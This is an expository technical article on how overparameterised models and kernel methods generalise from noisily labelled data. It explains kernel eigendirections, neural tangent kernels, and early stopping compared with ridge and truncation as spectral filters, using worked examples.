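# How overparameterised models generalise from noisy labels: the eigendirections of the kernel matrix and the spectrum of the target

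## Noisy labels, kernel matrices and eigendirections

An overparameterised model has enough parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to fit any labels on its training set, including random ones. Most large neural networks are overparameterised, and most large training sets contain wrong labels, known as label noise, such as a photograph of a fox labelled "dog" or a misread meter. An overparameterised model can fit these errors too, yet it often learns the correct pattern first and predicts well. *Simple and effective regularization methods for training on noisily labeled data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) reports 84% accuracy on clean test images for a standard image-recognition network trained with 60% of its labels corrupted. Stopping training before the network had fitted every label made this possible.

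The main explanation uses the kernel matrix, a table of similarities between the training inputs. Its eigenvectors are patterns that labels can follow. Clean labels tend to lie along the few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which training fits quickly, while random errors spread thinly over all the eigenvectors.

### Kinds of label noise

Each training input $x_i$, for $i = 1, \dots, n$, has a clean label $y_i$ and a noisy label $\tilde y_i$. The training set contains the noisy labels.

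Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability $\eta$ of being flipped. With $C$ classes, a label changes to each wrong class with probability $\eta/(C-1)$, as in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) instead redrew each label with probability $p$, uniformly from all the classes, including the right one. With ten classes and $p = 0.5$, this makes 45% of the labels wrong rather than 50%, so noise levels in different papers are not always directly comparable.

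Class-dependent noise gives each class its own chances of error, which a transition matrix records with one row per true class (*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, 2026). Pair noise, a common test case, sends most of a class's wrong labels to a single similar class, such as cats to dogs. According to *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), pair noise is harder to handle than symmetric noise because the wrong labels look plausible. Hu and colleagues note that no method can recover the right label unless it stays more likely than any particular wrong one. For symmetric noise over ten classes, this condition holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels flip.

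With instance-dependent noise, the chance of error also varies with the input itself, so a blurred photograph is mislabelled more often than a sharp one. This is closer to how people and search engines make mistakes. Yilmaz and Heckel (2020), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, gathered images by keyword, which left about half the training labels wrong. They found these errors easier to fit and less harmful than artificial random flips. This seems to conflict with the result on pair noise, but the mistakes differ. Many of the wrong images in their collection belonged to no class at all (a screenshot under "dog"), whereas pair noise labels real cats as dogs.

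When labels are numbers rather than classes, the usual model is additive noise, $\tilde y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the target function $f^*$ gives the clean label and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Most of the theory uses this form, and random flips fit it too. In *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces*, Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008) split any label vector into its expected value given the inputs and a remainder with mean zero. If the two classes are $+1$ and $-1$ and labels flip with probability $p$, the expected label is $(1-2p)y_i$ and the remainder has variance $4p(1-p)$. At 20% noise, the signal shrinks to 0.6 of its size but keeps the right sign everywhere, and the noise variance is 0.64. With instance-dependent flips, the error rate varies from input to input, so the signal shrinks by different amounts at different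 inputs, and the systematic part of the errors becomes part of the signal.

### Training error and population error

Because each training example has both a noisy label and a clean one, "error" can mean several things. Training error against the noisy labels is the share of training examples on which the model's prediction differs from $\tilde y_i$. It is the only one of these errors that can be computed from the noisy data alone. Training error against the clean labels is the share on which the prediction differs from $y_i$. Population error is the expected error on a new input from the same source, measured against the clean label unless stated otherwise. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the error on the training sample empirical error and the error on new data true risk.

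Error on the noisy labels and error on the clean ones can move in opposite directions. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. If 20% of the labels are wrong, an interpolating model has zero training error against the noisy labels and 20% against the clean ones. A model that had recovered the true labels would show the reverse. In Yilmaz and Heckel's experiment, about half of the labels were wrong. After about 30 passes through the data, their network matched almost 100% of the labels on a subset known to be clean, but only about 65% of the labels overall. These rounded figures imply that it had already fitted about 30% of the wrong labels, which is more than the "very few" Yilmaz and Heckel describe.

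Success on the training set also does not guarantee success on new inputs. Hu and colleagues criticise an earlier theorem on early stopping because it guaranteed that a network would fit the correct labels on its training data but did not cover unseen data.

If the test labels are also noisy, the reported error needs converting to recover the population error. With two classes and labels flipped at rate $p$, a model with population error $e$ disagrees with the noisy test labels at rate $p + (1-2p)e$. For example, a model with 10% population error has a measured error of 26% when a fifth of the test labels are flipped. For squared error with additive noise, the correction is simpler because the noise adds the same constant $\sigma^2$ for every model.

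### Networks that fit random labels

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues made label noise a theoretical puzzle as well as a practical problem. They trained standard image classifiers on random labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

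Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network.

This caused trouble for the classical theory of generalisation, which bounds the gap between training error and population error by the capacity of a class of models, roughly its ability to fit any possible training sample. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the bound tightens as capacity falls. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best model in the class at fitting random $\pm 1$ labels, which is in effect what the random-label experiment tests. For these networks it should be close to 1, its largest value, and the bound then allows any population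 error. Uniform stability, which measures how much one training example can change the result, is also the same for true labels as for random ones. Both runs used the same architecture, optimiser and images and differed only in the labels, so an explanation of why one network generalises and the other does not has to involve the labels.

When Zhang and colleagues varied $p$ from 0 to 1, their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of label corruption. Test error rose steadily with $p$ towards 90%, the error rate for guessing among ten classes, so at intermediate levels the networks still learned from the correct labels despite memorising every wrong one. The experiment cannot separate the harm done by memorising wrong labels from the effect of having fewer correct labels to learn from, because both change with $p$.

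### The kernel matrix and its eigendirections

A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Formally, it is the inner product of two lists of features, one computed from each input. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel matrix, or Gram matrix, is the $n$ by $n$ table $K$ with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$.

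Consider four photographs, two of cats and two of trucks, and a kernel that gives 1 for a photograph with itself, 0.8 for two of the same kind and 0.1 for a cat with a truck:

| | cat 1 | cat 2 | truck 1 | truck 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| truck 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| truck 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

An eigenvector $u$ of $K$ is a list of four numbers that $K$ only rescales, so $Ku = \lambda u$, where the factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Since the list has one number per photograph, it can also be read as a pattern of labels over the training set, called an eigendirection. Kernel matrices are symmetric, so they always have $n$ perpendicular eigendirections, and their eigenvalues are never negative. Any label vector is a sum of pieces along these eigendirections. The length of each piece is the absolute value of the inner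 product between the labels and the eigenvector scaled to length 1.

Label cats $+1$ and trucks $-1$. The clean label vector is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Now mislabel the second truck as a cat, which gives $(1, 1, -1, 1)$. The squared length of each vector divides up as follows:

| Eigendirection (before scaling) | Eigenvalue | Share of clean labels | Share with one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | 2.0 | 0% | 25% |
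| $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ | 1.6 | 100% | 25% |
| $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ | 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

The clean labels lie entirely along one eigendirection with a large eigenvalue. The flip moves half of the label vector's squared length to the eigendirection that separates the two trucks, which has a small eigenvalue.

The top eigendirections have the few largest eigenvalues, and the tail eigendirections are the rest. Some papers call the space spanned by the top eigendirections the information space and the space spanned by the tail the nuisance space. Alignment is the share of a label vector's squared length that lies along the top eigendirections. If we count two eigendirections as the top, the clean labels above have alignment 1 and the flipped labels 0.5. A low-rank target has labels that lie wholly or almost wholly along a few eigendirections. We have to choose where the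 top ends, which is easy here because the eigenvalues drop from 1.6 to 0.2, but harder when they shrink gradually.

With only four examples, the noise looks more orderly than it is. With 500 photographs of each kind and the same similarities, there are still only two large eigenvalues, and flipping one label produces a change in the label vector with just 0.2% of its squared length along their eigendirections. Braun and colleagues give the general reason. The eigenvectors depend only on the inputs, so if the label errors are independent and have equal variance, the expected squared size of the noise is the same along every eigendirection, and the top $k$ of the $n$ directions together get a share $k/n$. If the errors are independent but their variances differ, the noise variance along any one direction is still no larger than that of the noisiest label.

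Clean labels are not guaranteed to lie in the top eigendirections. Suppose the task were to tell daylight photographs from flash photographs, with one cat and one truck of each kind. The clean labels would be $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which lies wholly in the tail. Every label would be correct, but with this kernel the labels would look just like noise. Braun and colleagues warn that the same can happen with kernels that fail to model part of a problem. Alignment therefore depends on both the kernel and the task, so one has to measure it for each pair.

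### From the sample to the whole population

The kernel matrix depends on which $n$ inputs happened to be in the training set. Its counterpart for the whole population of inputs is the integral operator, which turns a function $f$ into the function

$$T_k f(s) = \int k(s, t)\, f(t)\, dP(t),$$

a similarity-weighted average of $f$ over the distribution $P$ of inputs. An eigenfunction $\psi_i$ is a function that $T_k$ only rescales, by a population eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The eigenfunctions are perpendicular to one another in the sense that the average of $\psi_i(x)\psi_j(x)$ over inputs is zero, and they play the part that eigenvectors play in the sample. The target function becomes a sum of them,

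$$f^*(x) = \sum_i \zeta_i \psi_i(x),$$

where the coefficient $\zeta_i$ is the average of $\psi_i(x) f^*(x)$ over inputs. In the photograph example one eigenfunction is $+1$ on every cat and $-1$ on every truck, and the target consists of that one term.

Replacing the average over all inputs with an average over the sample turns $T_k f = \lambda f$ into $\frac{1}{n} K u = \lambda u$, where $u$ lists the values of $f$ at the training inputs. So an eigenvalue of $K$ divided by $n$ approximates a population eigenvalue. *On some spectral properties of stochastic similarity matrices for data clustering* (2019) credits Baker with the first formal proof of this result. With four photographs, the two large eigenvalues divided by $n$ are 0.5 and 0.4. With a thousand, they are 0.4502 and 0.3502, close to the limits 0.45 and 0.35, and the other 998 have shrunk to 0.0002. Braun and colleagues, like many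 others, include the division by $n$ in the kernel matrix itself, so the eigenvalues in two papers can differ by a factor of $n$ because of this convention alone.

Braun (2006) notes in *Accurate Error Bounds for the Eigenvalues of the Kernel Matrix* that, for large $n$, the typical approximation error is proportional to the eigenvalue and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is smaller for small eigenvalues. Braun also proves finite-sample bounds that keep most of this scaling but shrink somewhat more slowly with $n$.

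Eigenvectors need more care, because a random sample can mix them when their eigenvalues nearly coincide. The space that a group of them spans is more stable, which is a good reason to treat the top eigendirections as a block. Rosasco, Belkin and De Vito (2010), in *On Learning with Integral Operators*, bound the error in the space of the top eigenvectors by a quantity that depends on the gap between the last eigenvalue in the group and the next one down. Bae and Polonik (2026), in *First-order asymptotic expansions for spectral convergence of compact self-adjoint operators*, extend such results to any finite group of eigenvalues separated from the rest by a gap, for a continuous kernel, a compact space of inputs and independent samples.

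In the population version, a target should align well if $f^* = T_k h$ for some function $h$ with finite average square, which makes the target a similarity-weighted average of $h$. Braun and colleagues show that $\zeta_i$ then equals $\lambda_i$ times the corresponding coefficient of $h$, so the target's coefficients shrink at least as fast as the eigenvalues. They prove that the same holds in a finite sample up to a small additive error. With a continuous kernel, $T_k h$ is always continuous, so labels that jump from $-1$ to $+1$ at a class boundary can meet this condition only if the inputs leave a gap between the classes.

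### Wide networks as kernel methods

A neural network does not come with a kernel, but a very wide one, with a great many units in each layer, acquires one in training. Hu and colleagues summarise the argument for squared loss. Write $f(\theta, x)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$. As a network gets wider, each parameter has to move less from its random starting value $\theta_0$ for the output to change by a given amount. In a wide enough network the parameters stay so close to $\theta_0$ that a straight-line approximation is accurate throughout training:

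$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x),\ \theta - \theta_0 \rangle.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x)$, which measures how sensitive the output at $x$ is to each parameter, is a fixed list of features of $x$. Gradient descent moves $\theta$ along a weighted sum of the training inputs' features. The resulting change in the output at any input $x$ is therefore a weighted sum of inner products between the features of $x$ and those of the training inputs. These inner products define the kernel $k(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x), \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x') \rangle$, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel, or NTK (Montúfar, 2024, *Spectral biases*).

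If the network's outputs start near zero and $K$ has an inverse, training to the end gives the prediction

$$x \mapsto k(x, X)\, K^{-1} \tilde y,$$

where $k(x, X)$ is the row of similarities between $x$ and the training inputs. On the training inputs themselves the row becomes $K$, which cancels $K^{-1}$ and leaves $\tilde y$: the network interpolates, errors included. A network with several classes has one output per class and one label vector per output, and all of them share the same kernel.

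Real networks depart from this picture because, at finite width, the gradients change as the parameters move, and the kernel therefore drifts during training. Montúfar notes that the usual proofs keep the drift small by assuming a width that grows as a power of $n$. If that power were two, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require layers of 2.5 billion units. Montúfar's own results with Benjamin Bowman reduce the required width to one proportional to $n$, but only for the early part of training. The argument that noise spreads evenly over the eigendirections requires them to be independent of the noise, but a kernel that changes during training comes to depend on the labels, including the wrong ones. For a real network, that argument is secure only for the kernel at the start of training. Practitioners also often train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, for which the formula above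 does not hold.

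## Calculation: how training fits one eigendirection after another

If the kernel stays fixed during training, we can calculate a model's predictions on its training inputs after any number of steps with a little algebra. Each eigendirection of the kernel matrix is fitted at its own speed. Whether stopping early helps depends on how the signal and the noise are divided between the fast directions and the slow ones.

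### The residual after t steps

Suppose the model is linear in its parameters, as a very wide network nearly is, so that $f(x) = \langle \phi(x), \theta \rangle$. Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that defines the kernel. Let $f_t$ be the vector of the model's predictions on the $n$ training inputs after $t$ steps. The residual $r_t = \tilde y - f_t$ is the part of the noisy labels that the model has not yet fitted.

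Gradient descent on the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}\|\tilde y - f\|^2$ adds $\eta \sum_j r_j \phi(x_j)$ to the parameters at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction at $x_i$ therefore changes by $\eta \sum_j k(x_i, x_j) r_j$, which is entry $i$ of $\eta K r_t$. The residual changes by the same amount with the opposite sign, so

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta K)\, r_t, \qquad r_t = (I - \eta K)^t\, r_0.$$

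If all predictions start at zero, $r_0$ is simply $\tilde y$. Because $K u_i = \lambda_i u_i$, each step multiplies the part of the residual along the eigendirection $u_i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$:

$$\langle u_i, r_t \rangle = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t\, \langle u_i, \tilde y \rangle.$$

Progress along one eigendirection has no effect on the others. The step size must stay below $2/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, for the residual along the top direction to shrink. Below $1/\lambda_1$, each step multiplies the residual along every direction by a factor between 0 and 1. Because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size for all directions, those with much smaller eigenvalues need many steps.

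In an example with 100 inputs in two groups of 50, the kernel gives each input a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.8 with the other members of its group and 0 with the other group. The top two eigendirections are the patterns that are constant within each group, with eigenvalue $0.2 + 50 \times 0.8 = 40.2$. The other 98, the tail, are patterns that sum to zero within each group, with eigenvalue 0.2. With a step size of 0.02, a little under the limit of $1/40.2 \approx 0.025$, each step multiplies the residual by 0.196 along the top directions and by 0.996 along the tail. After 3 steps, training has fitted over 99% of the initial residual along the top two directions and about 1% along the tail. After 1,000 steps, it has fitted about 98% along the tail as well.

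Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the formula also holds approximately for a two-layer network whose first layer is trained from a small random start. With high probability, the length of the network's residual stays within a chosen tolerance of the formula's value at every step. The theorem requires the number of units to grow at least as fast as $n^7$, which for 100 inputs means $10^{14}$ units before the other factors are included.

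Arora and colleagues used the result to explain why the networks of Zhang and colleagues took longer to fit random labels than true ones. If one group in the two-group example is labelled $+1$ and the other $-1$, these clean labels lie entirely along the top directions, and two steps bring the squared training error below 1% of its starting value. Purely random labels have on average 98% of their squared length in the tail, and the same reduction takes about 570 steps. This gap is far larger than the one Zhang and colleagues saw because the example's kernel has only two eigenvalues, one 200 times the other.

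### Unfitted signal and fitted noise

Now flip 20% of the labels at random. As in the earlier calculation for random flips, the noisy label vector is a signal $s$, equal to 0.6 times the clean labels, plus noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.64$. Write $s_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ for their parts along $u_i$, and let

$$g_i = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t$$

be the fraction of that direction that training has fitted after $t$ steps. The model's prediction along $u_i$ is $g_i(s_i + \varepsilon_i)$, so it misses the signal by

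$$s_i - g_i(s_i + \varepsilon_i) = (1 - g_i)\, s_i - g_i\, \varepsilon_i.$$

The first term is unfitted signal and the second is fitted noise. To get the expected error, square this, average over the random flips and divide by $n$. The product of the two terms averages to zero because the noise has mean zero, which leaves

$$E_{\text{clean}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - g_i)^2 s_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i g_i^2.$$

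This is the training error measured against the signal rather than the full-size clean labels. Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, use the same decomposition and call the two sums the (squared) bias and the variance.

Against the noisy labels, the model misses by $(1 - g_i)(s_i + \varepsilon_i)$ along $u_i$, and the expected error is

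$$E_{\text{noisy}}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - g_i)^2 (s_i^2 + \sigma^2).$$

Every $g_i$ rises with time, so every term of this sum falls. The error against the noisy labels therefore never rises, and it is lowest at the end of training, when the model interpolates.

Error against the clean labels is the sum of the unfitted signal, which falls during training, and the fitted noise, which rises. Early in training, the fitted fractions $g_i$ are close to zero and their squares are much smaller, so the fitted noise grows slowly while the unfitted signal drops quickly. Near interpolation, the squares $(1 - g_i)^2$ are almost flat, so the unfitted signal barely changes while the fitted noise keeps growing. With small steps, the error therefore falls at first and rises at the end for any kernel, so its minimum comes before interpolation, provided that there is some noise and that some of the signal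 lies along a direction with a positive eigenvalue.

The table shows averages over the random flips for the two-group example.

| Steps | Top fitted | Tail fitted | Unfitted signal | Fitted noise | Error against clean labels | Error against noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.3600 | 0 | 0.3600 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 80.4% | 0.4% | 0.0138 | 0.0083 | 0.0221 | 0.6365 |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.0005 | 0.0119 | 0.0124 | 0.6178 |
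| 3 | 99.2% | 1.2% | 0.0000 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 | 0.6123 |
| 10 | 100% | 3.9% | 0.0000 | 0.0138 | 0.0138 | 0.5789 |
| 100 | 100% | 33.0% | 0.0000 | 0.0812 | 0.0812 | 0.2814 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.0000 | 0.6174 | 0.6174 | 0.0002 |

Most of the noise is harmless for the first few dozen steps. The top two directions hold only 2% of it, which adds 0.0128 to the error once the model has fitted them, and the model fits the other 98% slowly. If training continues indefinitely, the error against the clean labels approaches 0.64, the full noise variance.

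The classification error in the same run changes abruptly. Suppose that exactly 10 of the 50 labels in each group are wrong. In the group labelled $+1$, the noisy labels average 0.6, and the model quickly predicts about 0.6 for all 50 inputs. As training fits the tail, the predictions for the mislabelled inputs move towards $-1$ and equal $0.6 - 1.6\,g$, where $g$ is the fitted fraction of the tail. They stay positive through step 117, so until then the model assigns every training input its true class. At step 118 the predictions for all the mislabelled inputs change sign, and the error against the clean labels jumps from zero to 20%. The change is this abrupt only because every tail direction has the same eigenvalue.

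The dip also appears when the eigenvalues shrink gradually. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, ran gradient descent on 100 evenly spaced inputs, with labels from a V-shaped function plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. With each of two kernels, error against the true function reached its minimum by about step 20 and then rose. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, simulated a linear model with 200 examples, 500 features and only five informative directions. Test error dropped within a few iterations and then climbed slowly. The part of the error from the informative directions fell quickly, while the part from the other directions rose slowly.

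In practice we can measure only the error against the noisy labels, which has no minimum to stop at. Averyanov and Celisse give two stopping rules. The first stops training when the unfitted signal first drops to the level of the fitted noise. The error there is at most twice the lowest error on the whole path, because the unfitted signal is at least as large before the crossing as at it, and the fitted noise is at least as large after it. Using this rule requires knowing the signal, so it serves only as a benchmark. The second rule requires only the noise variance $\sigma^2$. It stops training when the error against the noisy labels has fallen to $\sigma^2$, the error of a model that matched the signal exactly. With the averages in the table, the second rule stops after one step, with an error of 0.0221 against the clean labels, 1.8 times the minimum. Its stopping time varies a good deal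 from sample to sample when the noise is strong or the kernel matrix has many non-zero eigenvalues, so Averyanov and Celisse smooth the error to reduce this variation.

This calculation covers the training inputs. On new inputs, the error need not rise late in training. According to Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), the population error for some kernels keeps falling until the model interpolates.

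### When part of the signal lies in the tail

So far the clean labels have lain entirely along the top directions. Suppose instead that five inputs in each group really belong to the other class, although their kernel values match those of the rest of the group. The clean labels in the first group now average 0.8 instead of 1, so only 64% of their squared length lies along the top directions. The other 36% is in the tail, and early stopping treats it like noise.

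After 3 steps the error against the clean labels is 0.139, eleven times as high as before. The best stopping point moves from step 2 to about step 47, where the error is 0.120, almost ten times the earlier minimum. Unfitted signal accounts for 0.089 of this error. Training longer would fit more of the signal, but it would fit the noise in the tail at the same rate, and the tail holds almost five times as much noise as signal.

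Suppose exactly a fifth of the labels flip among the ordinary inputs and a fifth among the exceptions. In the first group, 13 inputs now have the label $-1$: nine ordinary inputs with wrong labels and four exceptions with right ones. All 13 have the same label and the same similarities to the rest of the group, so the model makes the same prediction for them at every step. Through step 97 that prediction is positive, and the model misclassifies all five exceptions, which are 10% of the group. From step 98 it is negative, so the model gets four of the exceptions right but nine ordinary inputs wrong, and its error against the clean labels doubles to 20%. No stopping time separates the four exceptions from the nine ordinary inputs. Separating them requires a kernel that distinguishes the exceptions from the rest of their group, or information besides the labels.

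### Early stopping, ridge and truncation as filters

Early stopping fits a fraction $g_i$ of each eigendirection, and that fraction depends only on the eigenvalue. Other ways of limiting how much noise a model fits have the same form. The fraction as a function of the eigenvalue is called a spectral filter.

A ridge penalty changes the training objective rather than the stopping time. Ridge regression minimises $\|\tilde y - f\|^2 + \rho\|\theta\|^2$, where the ridge strength $\rho$ controls how strongly large parameters are penalised. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\rho\,\theta = \sum_j r_j \phi(x_j)$, so $f = K r / \rho$. Along $u_i$, the fitted part is $\lambda_i/\rho$ times the unfitted part, so the fitted fraction is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \rho)$. Hard truncation, which is cruder, fits the noisy labels completely along every direction whose eigenvalue is at least $\rho$ and ignores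 the rest.

| Method | Fraction fitted at eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Fraction left unfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping after $t$ steps | $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$ | $(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$ |
| Ridge with strength $\rho$ | $\lambda/(\lambda + \rho)$ | $\rho/(\lambda + \rho)$ |
| Hard truncation at $\rho$ | 1 if $\lambda \geq \rho$, otherwise 0 | 0 if $\lambda \geq \rho$, otherwise 1 |

The two error formulas above hold for all three methods, with the appropriate fraction in place of $g_i$. They also give the best possible fraction for a single direction. Minimising $(1-g)^2 s_i^2 + g^2\sigma^2$ over $g$ gives

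$$g_i^* = \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The ideal fraction in this expression depends on how much signal a direction carries, not on its eigenvalue. Nobody knows the signal in advance, so a spectral filter uses the eigenvalue as a substitute. This works well as long as signal and eigenvalues shrink together, but it fails for the ten exceptions above. *Generalization Error of Spectral Algorithms* (Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky, 2024) extends the idea to new inputs and shows that the population error is a quadratic function of the filter, so each problem has an optimal filter.

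As a rule of thumb, stopping after $t$ steps corresponds to a ridge strength of $\rho = 1/(\eta t)$. When $\eta t\lambda$ is small, early stopping fits a fraction of about $\eta t\lambda$ and ridge fits about $\lambda/\rho$, so the two agree under this rule. For both, the transition from unfitted to fitted is around $\lambda = \rho$.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) give a second justification for the rule in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. They show that stopping gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) at time $T = \eta t$ gives exactly the solution of a ridge problem whose penalty strength is $\lambda/(e^{T\lambda} - 1)$ in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. In every direction where $T\lambda$ is small, the exponential is close to $1 + T\lambda$, so the strength is close to $1/T$. *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient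 Descent with Early Stopping* (2023) describes the ridge penalty with strength $1/T$ as a first-order approximation of the penalty implicit in early stopping.

The approximation breaks down at large eigenvalues. With small steps and matched settings, the fractions fitted are:

| $\lambda/\rho$ | Early stopping | Ridge | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0% |
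| 1 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

Ridge leaves a noticeable part of the top directions unfitted because its unfitted fraction shrinks only in proportion to $\rho$, while that of early stopping shrinks exponentially with time. In the two-group example, 3 steps correspond to $\rho = 1/(0.02 \times 3) \approx 16.7$. At that strength, ridge fits 1.2% of the tail, as gradient descent does, but only 71% of the top directions, where gradient descent fits 99%. Ridge cannot reproduce the 3 steps exactly because it applies one strength to all directions, and an exact match would need 16.5 in the tail and 0.3 in the top directions.

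### How much the choice of filter matters

In the two-group example with all the signal at the top, the errors against the clean labels are as follows:

| Method | Top fitted | Tail fitted | Error against clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, 3 steps | 99.2% | 1.2% | 0.0127 |
| Ridge, matching strength 16.7 | 70.7% | 1.2% | 0.0374 |
| Truncation at 16.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.0128 |
| Early stopping, best time (2 steps) | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.0124 |
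| Ridge, best strength (about 3.8) | 91.4% | 5.0% | 0.0149 |

At matching settings, ridge has three times the error of early stopping, but most of that gap comes from the matching rule. After tuning, ridge is only 20% worse. The remaining gap arises because a weaker penalty would fit the signal better but would also fit more of the noise in the 98 tail directions. When the ten exceptions move part of the signal into the tail, ridge does slightly better, with a best error of 0.1197 against 0.1202 for early stopping. Truncation at the same cut then fits none of the tail signal, and its error is 0.142.

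Ali and colleagues bound the error of early-stopped gradient flow relative to ridge at matching settings, using two inequalities that hold for every $x = T\lambda$. Because $e^{-x} \leq 1/(1+x)$, early stopping never leaves more signal unfitted than ridge does. Because $1 - e^{-x} \leq 1.2985\,x/(1+x)$, it fits at most 1.2985 times as large a fraction of the noise. Squaring that number gives 1.6862, so the error of early stopping on the training inputs is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any signal and any features. The bound is looser for ordinary gradient descent, which takes larger steps. A single step with $\eta\lambda = 1$ fits a direction completely where ridge fits half of it, so the same argument gives a factor of 4.

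Ali and colleagues compared ridge regression with early stopping, averaging over signals that favour no direction. With both methods tuned as well as possible, early stopping's error was between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, their lowest errors differed by less than half a percent.

Averaging over signals with no preferred direction favours ridge, because ridge with the right strength is then the optimal method. This assumption about the signal is a poor model of clean labels that concentrate in the top directions. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) drop it in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* and study the population error. They prove that gradient descent with $1/(\eta t)$ equal to the ridge strength has an error at most a constant times that of ridge, provided that the signal is not too large relative to the noise. The reverse does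 not hold, because for some problems the error of ridge shrinks more slowly than that of gradient descent as the data grow, even with the best ridge strength.

When population eigenvalues fall as $1/i^2$, the error of gradient descent shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-8/9}$ for a class of signals that concentrate strongly enough in the top directions, while the error of ridge cannot shrink faster than $n^{-4/5}$ across the class. This limit is known as saturation. Velikanov and colleagues attribute it to ridge not fitting the main features of the target fully enough, a weakness visible in the tables above. A related measure, the qualification of a filter, is how quickly the unfitted fraction can shrink as the penalty weakens. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing* gives ridge a qualification of 1 and gradient descent an unlimited one. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization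 of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) shows the same contrast and also lists iterated ridge, which applies ridge again to its own residual and so fits the top directions more completely.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study a model in which some labels follow a simple linear rule and the rest are random. For kernels that put enough weight on the linear part, the best ridge strength gives a strictly lower population error than the best stopping time. This is compatible with the result of Wu and colleagues, which holds only up to a constant factor and so allows ridge a small advantage. Their result rules out a large advantage for ridge that grows with the amount of data.

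Truncation has a similar guarantee. *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) proves that truncation with cut-off $\rho$ has at most four times the error of ridge with penalty $\rho$ on the training inputs. The proof compares the two methods in each eigendirection. Where the eigenvalue is at least $\rho$, ridge fits at least half of the direction, so its error from noise is at least a quarter of truncation's. Where the eigenvalue is smaller, ridge leaves at least half of the signal unfitted, so its error is at least a quarter of the error truncation makes by ignoring the direction.

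Ridge, however, can be arbitrarily worse than truncation. Dhillon and colleagues show this with a more extreme form of the two-group example, in which one strong direction holds all the signal and many weaker ones hold only noise. Any ridge strength low enough to fit the strong direction lets in too much noise from the others. Truncation avoids this trade-off, but it requires computing the eigenvectors and choosing a cut-off, and it loses everything below the cut-off. Gradient descent doesn't require the eigenvectors, because repeated multiplication by $I - \eta K$ shrinks the residual fastest in the strongest directions.

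## Proved bounds based on the size of the learned function

The calculation so far covers only the training inputs. A guarantee for new inputs must rule out functions that fit the training labels well but predict badly elsewhere. A classical argument rules these out when the function has a small norm, a measure of its size. Fitting clean labels along the top eigendirections takes only a small norm, while fitting random label errors takes a very large one.

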